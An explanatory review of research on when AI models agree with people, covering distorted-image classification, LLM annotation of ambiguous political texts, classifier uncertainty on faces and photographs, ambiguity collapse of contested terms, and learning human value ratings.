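Models and people agree less often on hard cases than on easy ones, but people also agree less with one another. The meaning of a disagreement depends on why the case is hard. A photograph of a dog may be so blurred that people take it for a bear, but the right answer is still "dog". A political speech may have two reasonable readings. Two people may understand a post the same way but disagree about whether it is hate speech, because they dispute what the term should cover.

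Models still make different mistakes from people on distorted photographs, even when they are just as accurate. Recent language models come closer on ambiguous texts, where they agree with people about as often as people agree with one another. Contested categories may have no single human answer for models to match.

### Distorted images with a right answer

In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) tested 90 people on 17 datasets of sketches, silhouettes and photographs with noise, blur and other distortions, and recorded 85,120 answers. As in the group's earlier experiments, people saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose from 16 categories. Several people judged the same images, so the researchers could compare errors image by image.

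The best of the 52 models tested were at least as accurate as people on most of the datasets, although people might have done better with more time. But the models mostly failed on different images than people did. On 12 datasets, the more accurate models did not make more human-like errors. On the other five, which included sketches, silhouettes and blurred photographs, a model's accuracy almost perfectly predicted its error consistency with people. People were still more accurate than the models on these five, so part of the link may exist because unequal accuracies limit error consistency.

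The models' errors resembled one another much more than they resembled people's. ResNet-50 and VGG-16 have different architectures but were trained on the same photographs, and their error consistency on edge drawings was 0.68. Between ResNet-50 and a copy trained on stylised images, it was only 0.10. The difference between the two pairs was smaller on sketches and almost disappeared on silhouettes. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that models trained on the same images learn the same shortcuts.

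A later benchmark, *LAION-C* (2025), used new distortions to test models trained on huge collections of web images. Error consistency between models and people ranged from 0.15 to 0.45. The benchmark has only one human answer per image, so it can't be used to measure how consistent two people would have been with each other.

Xu and colleagues returned to the 2021 data to deal with another problem. A given amount of blur may be much harder for people than a given amount of noise, so a model's scores on the two are not directly comparable. They therefore scored each distortion by how far it lowered human accuracy:

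logit = ln(accuracy / (1 − accuracy))

distortion score = (average logit with distortion − average logit without it) / standard deviation without it

For undistorted images, the average logit was 2.14, or about 89 per cent accuracy, and the standard deviation was 0.28. If people were right 70 per cent of the time on a set of noisy images, the logit would be 0.85 and the score would be (0.85 − 2.14) / 0.28, or about −4.6. A set of blurred images that people also got right 70 per cent of the time would get the same score.

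A statistical procedure sorted the scores into four groups: little or no distortion, mild distortion, severe distortion, and distortion so extreme that people could only guess. Xu and colleagues left out the extreme group when they ranked the models. They compared 31 models with people on error consistency and on how often two observers chose the same wrong label when both were wrong. They divided each model's agreement with people by the agreement between people.

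Overall, no model agreed with people nearly as closely as people agreed with each other. Under mild distortion, several models chose nearly the same wrong labels as people, but on different images. Vision-language models were the most consistently human-like across mild and severe distortion. Under mild distortion, convolutional networks were closer to people than vision transformers were, except on blurred images. Xu and colleagues give the opposite order in their introduction, but their statistical comparison clearly favours the convolutional networks. Under severe distortion, transformers were about as human-like as vision-language models, and convolutional networks were less human-like than both.

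One possible reason is that mild distortion leaves both texture and shape partly intact, so a network that classifies by texture can still fail on the same images as a person who classifies by shape. Severe distortion removes the fine detail that convolutional networks rely on.

Architecture or language may not have caused these differences. Most of the image-only models were trained on ImageNet, while the vision-language models were trained on far more images. Xu and colleagues also counted EfficientNet, a convolutional network, among their nine transformers. Their vision-language models were versions of CLIP and BLIP, which date from 2021 and 2022, so the ranking does not cover the leading models of 2026.

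Xu and colleagues consider human-like errors more acceptable because people can anticipate them. But when a person checks a model's work, it helps if the two make different errors. In the earlier example, two observers were each right on 80 of 100 images and both wrong on the same 10. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on only 4, so comparing their answers would reveal more of the mistakes.

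### Texts that divide people

Nakamura, Tan and Yean found in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) that language models tend to have trouble with the same texts as people. They took 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies and asked one yes-or-no question about the texts from each study, such as whether a text concerned taxes or used moral rhetoric. The three researchers and 13 language models answered separately, following the same written instructions.

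To compare a model with people, the researchers set aside one person's answers and looked at the other two people's. They counted a text as clear if those two people agreed and as ambiguous if not. They then checked how often the model agreed with the answers they had set aside. In the seven studies where people agreed most, the models' average agreement fell from about 0.89 on clear texts to 0.66 on ambiguous ones. In the other seven, it fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

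The models' scores on ambiguous texts can't be usefully compared with agreement between people. When two people give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, a third must agree with exactly one of them, so the third person's average agreement with the other two is always 0.5. The third person is always in the majority, so the 0.66 is how often the models gave the majority answer when people split two to one. Tossing a coin would score 0.5.

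A fairer comparison covers all the texts and uses Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the seven studies with more agreement, alpha was 0.61 among people and 0.47 to 0.64 between people and all the models except the oldest. In the other seven, it was 0.28 among people and 0.29 to 0.44 between people and the same models.

The models also disagreed with one another more on texts that divided people. The researchers measured this as:

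disagreement = 2p(1 − p)

Here p is the share of models that answered "yes", so the result is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. In the seven studies with more agreement, the result averaged 0.075 when the three people agreed and 0.250 when they did not. A split of 11 models to 2 would give about 0.26. Nakamura and colleagues suggest using splits among the models to find the texts that people should review.

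Unclear instructions caused some of the disagreement. For one study, on whether texts discussed an adversary's domestic politics, the researchers rewrote the instructions with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Agreement between people rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and agreement between people and several of the models reached between 0.54 and 0.64. Two of the smaller models did worse with the longer instructions. The three people had not trained together for any of the tasks, so an experienced team might agree more often.

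A smaller test in *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) found a similar drop in agreement. GPT-5.2 disagreed with the human consensus on 3 of 79 cases where people were confident and on 6 of 21 where they were unsure.

### Images that divide people

Image classifiers show a weaker version of the pattern found with text. Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, used two sets of images that many people had labelled. One was the 10,000 small photographs for which Peterson and colleagues collected about 50 labels each. The other contained 3,572 faces, and up to ten people chose one of eight emotions for each face. For each task, Singh and Pakrashi trained eight classifiers on one label per image. The table shows how often all eight gave the same answer.

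| | People unanimous (%) | People divided (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Small photographs | 93 | 78 |
| Faces | 81 | 46 |

For the small photographs, agreement among the classifiers was therefore a poor sign that people would agree. But the test counted people as divided even if only one of about 50 chose a different label. If each person pressed the wrong key 1 per cent of the time, about 40 per cent of unambiguous photographs would count as dividing people. Occasional slips matter much less for the faces, which had at most ten labels each.

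Correlations avoid this problem because they use the full spread of people's answers. The correlation between that spread and a single classifier's uncertainty ranged from 0.24 to 0.35 for the photographs and from 0.41 to 0.55 for the faces. Accepting only confident answers still left most of the ambiguity. Where the classifiers' average confidence exceeded 95 per cent, human disagreement was lower than on the full set by only about a quarter for photographs and a little over a third for faces.

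Training is a likely reason for the mismatch, because a network that learns from one label per image gets no direct information about which images people disagree on. Training on people's answers reduced the mismatch for the ambiguous digits and faces discussed earlier, and AligNet made models' uncertainty correspond more closely to human response times.

Researchers have proposed using a model's uncertainty to decide which medical recordings a clinician should check, or when a self-driving car should take evasive action. Results on faces and tiny photographs are weak evidence of whether this would work for medical scans, traffic scenes or images that platforms moderate. For example, specialists may disagree about a scan because they have different training rather than because the image is unclear. A direct test would need several specialists to label each scan, including the scans on which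 the model was confident.

### When people dispute the category

In 2023, an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to screen its library catalogue for books that depicted "sex acts", because a law had prohibited such books. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, give this as an example of language models being used to interpret disputed terms. They define ambiguity collapse as a model applying a single meaning to a term that has several legitimate ones, which bypasses the debate through which people would normally settle its meaning.

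Vague terms differ from ambiguous ones. "Tall" is vague because it refers only to height, but no exact height separates tall people from everyone else. Researchers could measure where each person puts the boundary, as they do for the boundary between a duck and a rabbit. "Harmful" is ambiguous as well as vague, because it can mean physical, emotional or reputational harm. Two people who disagree about whether a post is harmful may be judging different kinds of harm, so moving the boundary for one kind would not make them agree.

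People and institutions also impose single meanings. Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that language models differ because they do this across a huge number of questions, people often treat their confident answers as final, and the models usually lack procedures like those for appealing a court's or a regulator's interpretation. Moderation systems built on different models may also apply incompatible definitions of "hate speech" without any disclosure that a definition was chosen.

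The argument describes a risk but does not measure how often it causes harm. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models often have to choose one interpretation to be useful; for example, a platform can't leave a post half removed. The annotation study also shows that clearer instructions can settle some disagreements openly, before anyone applies the label. But Nakamura and colleagues warn that forcing every unclear text into a category can increase agreement while making the labels less valid.

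For research, they propose reporting a range. Suppose that 30 of 100 speeches clearly use moral rhetoric, 60 clearly do not, and 10 could reasonably be counted either way. The share that uses moral rhetoric is then between 30 and 40 per cent. If many speeches are unclear, the range may be too wide to be useful.

### Learning human value judgements

A model that judges similarity as people do might more easily learn what people consider right or wrong. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) tested this in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, using 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper and paying for a coffee. About 20 people rated how moral each action was from 0 to 100, and others rated how similar the actions were.

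The researchers then built simple learning programs, or agents, each of which used one of 20 language models' similarity ratings. An agent repeatedly chose an action and received roughly its average human rating as a reward. It used similarity to estimate the ratings of actions that it had not tried. In simplified form:

predicted rating = sum of (similarity × known rating) / sum of similarities

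Suppose that stealing a quarter has a rating of 10 and paying for a coffee has a rating of 70. If an agent treats refusing to pay a taxi driver as 0.8 similar to stealing and 0.2 similar to buying coffee, it predicts a rating of 22. If the similarities are reversed, it predicts 58. The researchers' threshold for a bad action is 50, so only the first prediction classifies the refusal as bad.

Each agent learned from 25 actions for up to 1,000 rounds and then chose among the other 25 without feedback. The more closely a language model's similarity ratings matched people's, the better its agent usually did on the new actions. The closeness of the match had a correlation of 0.63 with the average morality rating of the chosen actions and −0.69 with the number of bad choices. Wynn and colleagues repeated the experiment with nine other qualities, including fairness, honesty and compassion. For all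 but one, the correlation with the average rating was positive, ranging from 0.23 to 0.61.

The exception was the difficulty of an action, where the correlation was −0.24. The researchers suspect that difficulty depends too much on each person's abilities for an average rating to reflect a shared view.

The benefits were less consistent while the agents were still learning. For morality, agents with more human-like similarities received higher average rewards but also made slightly more bad choices. The researchers explain that most of these bad choices were actions rated just below 50, and that the agents chose far fewer very bad actions.

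The reported statistical significance is probably overstated. A correlation of 0.13 among 20 models could easily arise by chance, yet the researchers report some correlations of this size as highly significant. Their tests probably treated each model's 100 runs as independent evidence.

The researchers found better evidence that similarity itself matters when they gradually shifted the models' similarity ratings towards people's, and the agents improved on every measure. But human-like similarity is not always best. In a control experiment where the reward depended only on the number of characters in a description, agents that judged similarity by length learned better than those that used human ratings.

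The effect was much weaker in nine chatbots that chose actions directly. The correlation between their similarity to people and their average reward was only 0.10. The chatbots already rarely chose immoral actions, so they had little room to improve.

The experiment does not show how a model would handle contested values. Its raters were English speakers in the United States, and the agents learned only the raters' average ratings, which may match nobody's view when they are split.

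A model may also relate values to one another in ways their descriptions do not suggest. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, trained four language models on one value at a time and measured how each model's behaviour changed on other values. They used 49 values for training and 66 for testing, all from Anthropic's document on how its Claude models should behave.

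Similarity between the written descriptions of two values hardly predicted whether training on one would affect the other, with a correlation of 0.05. The models' internal activity as they processed responses that followed or violated each value was the best predictor, with a correlation of about 0.45.

Liu and colleagues found that the internal similarities between values were much the same across models, with an average correlation of 0.84. They did not compare these similarities with people's judgements, so the finding does not show that models organise values as people do.

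### Whose answer should a model match?

A model should give the right answer for an image if there is one, even when most people get it wrong. When there is no single right answer, developers can train the model to match the majority, the spread of people's answers, or a particular person or community.

*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that models should match the proportions of people's answers, because these contain more information than any single vote. Suppose 70 per cent of people think a face shows fear and 30 per cent think it shows surprise. A model that gives the two emotions these probabilities can still answer "fear", but it can also send the image to a person for review. A model that learned only the majority answer could not tell this face from one that everyone found fearful. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) compares training on the proportions directly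 with training on individual answers drawn at random.

*Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) points out that matching the spread of people's answers is not the same as making good decisions. It proposes a measure that penalises a wrong answer more when people agree more strongly. If the penalty is the gap between the shares of people who chose each of two labels, ten errors on images that divide people 95 to 5 would receive a total penalty of 9, while ten errors on images that divide them 55 to 45 would receive 1. This suits cases where disagreement means that either answer is acceptable, but it suits contested categories less well because it penalises lightly the mistakes that matter most to a minority.

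The spread of answers also doesn't show who disagrees. Suppose that 30 per cent of people call a post hateful. Everyone might be unsure, or 30 per cent might recognise a coded insult that the rest have never heard. In the second case, a model that gives the majority answer will be wrong for the same people every time. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* cites evidence that people's backgrounds influence what they consider polite, and that people differ systematically in where they put category boundaries. To detect such patterns, researchers have to record who gave each answer.

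A personal filter could use this information to follow its owner's boundary, but a platform with one rule for everyone has to side with either the 30 per cent or the 70, and the survey alone isn't enough to decide which. Gur-Arieh and colleagues worry that the model's developers may make this choice without having to justify it to the people it affects.
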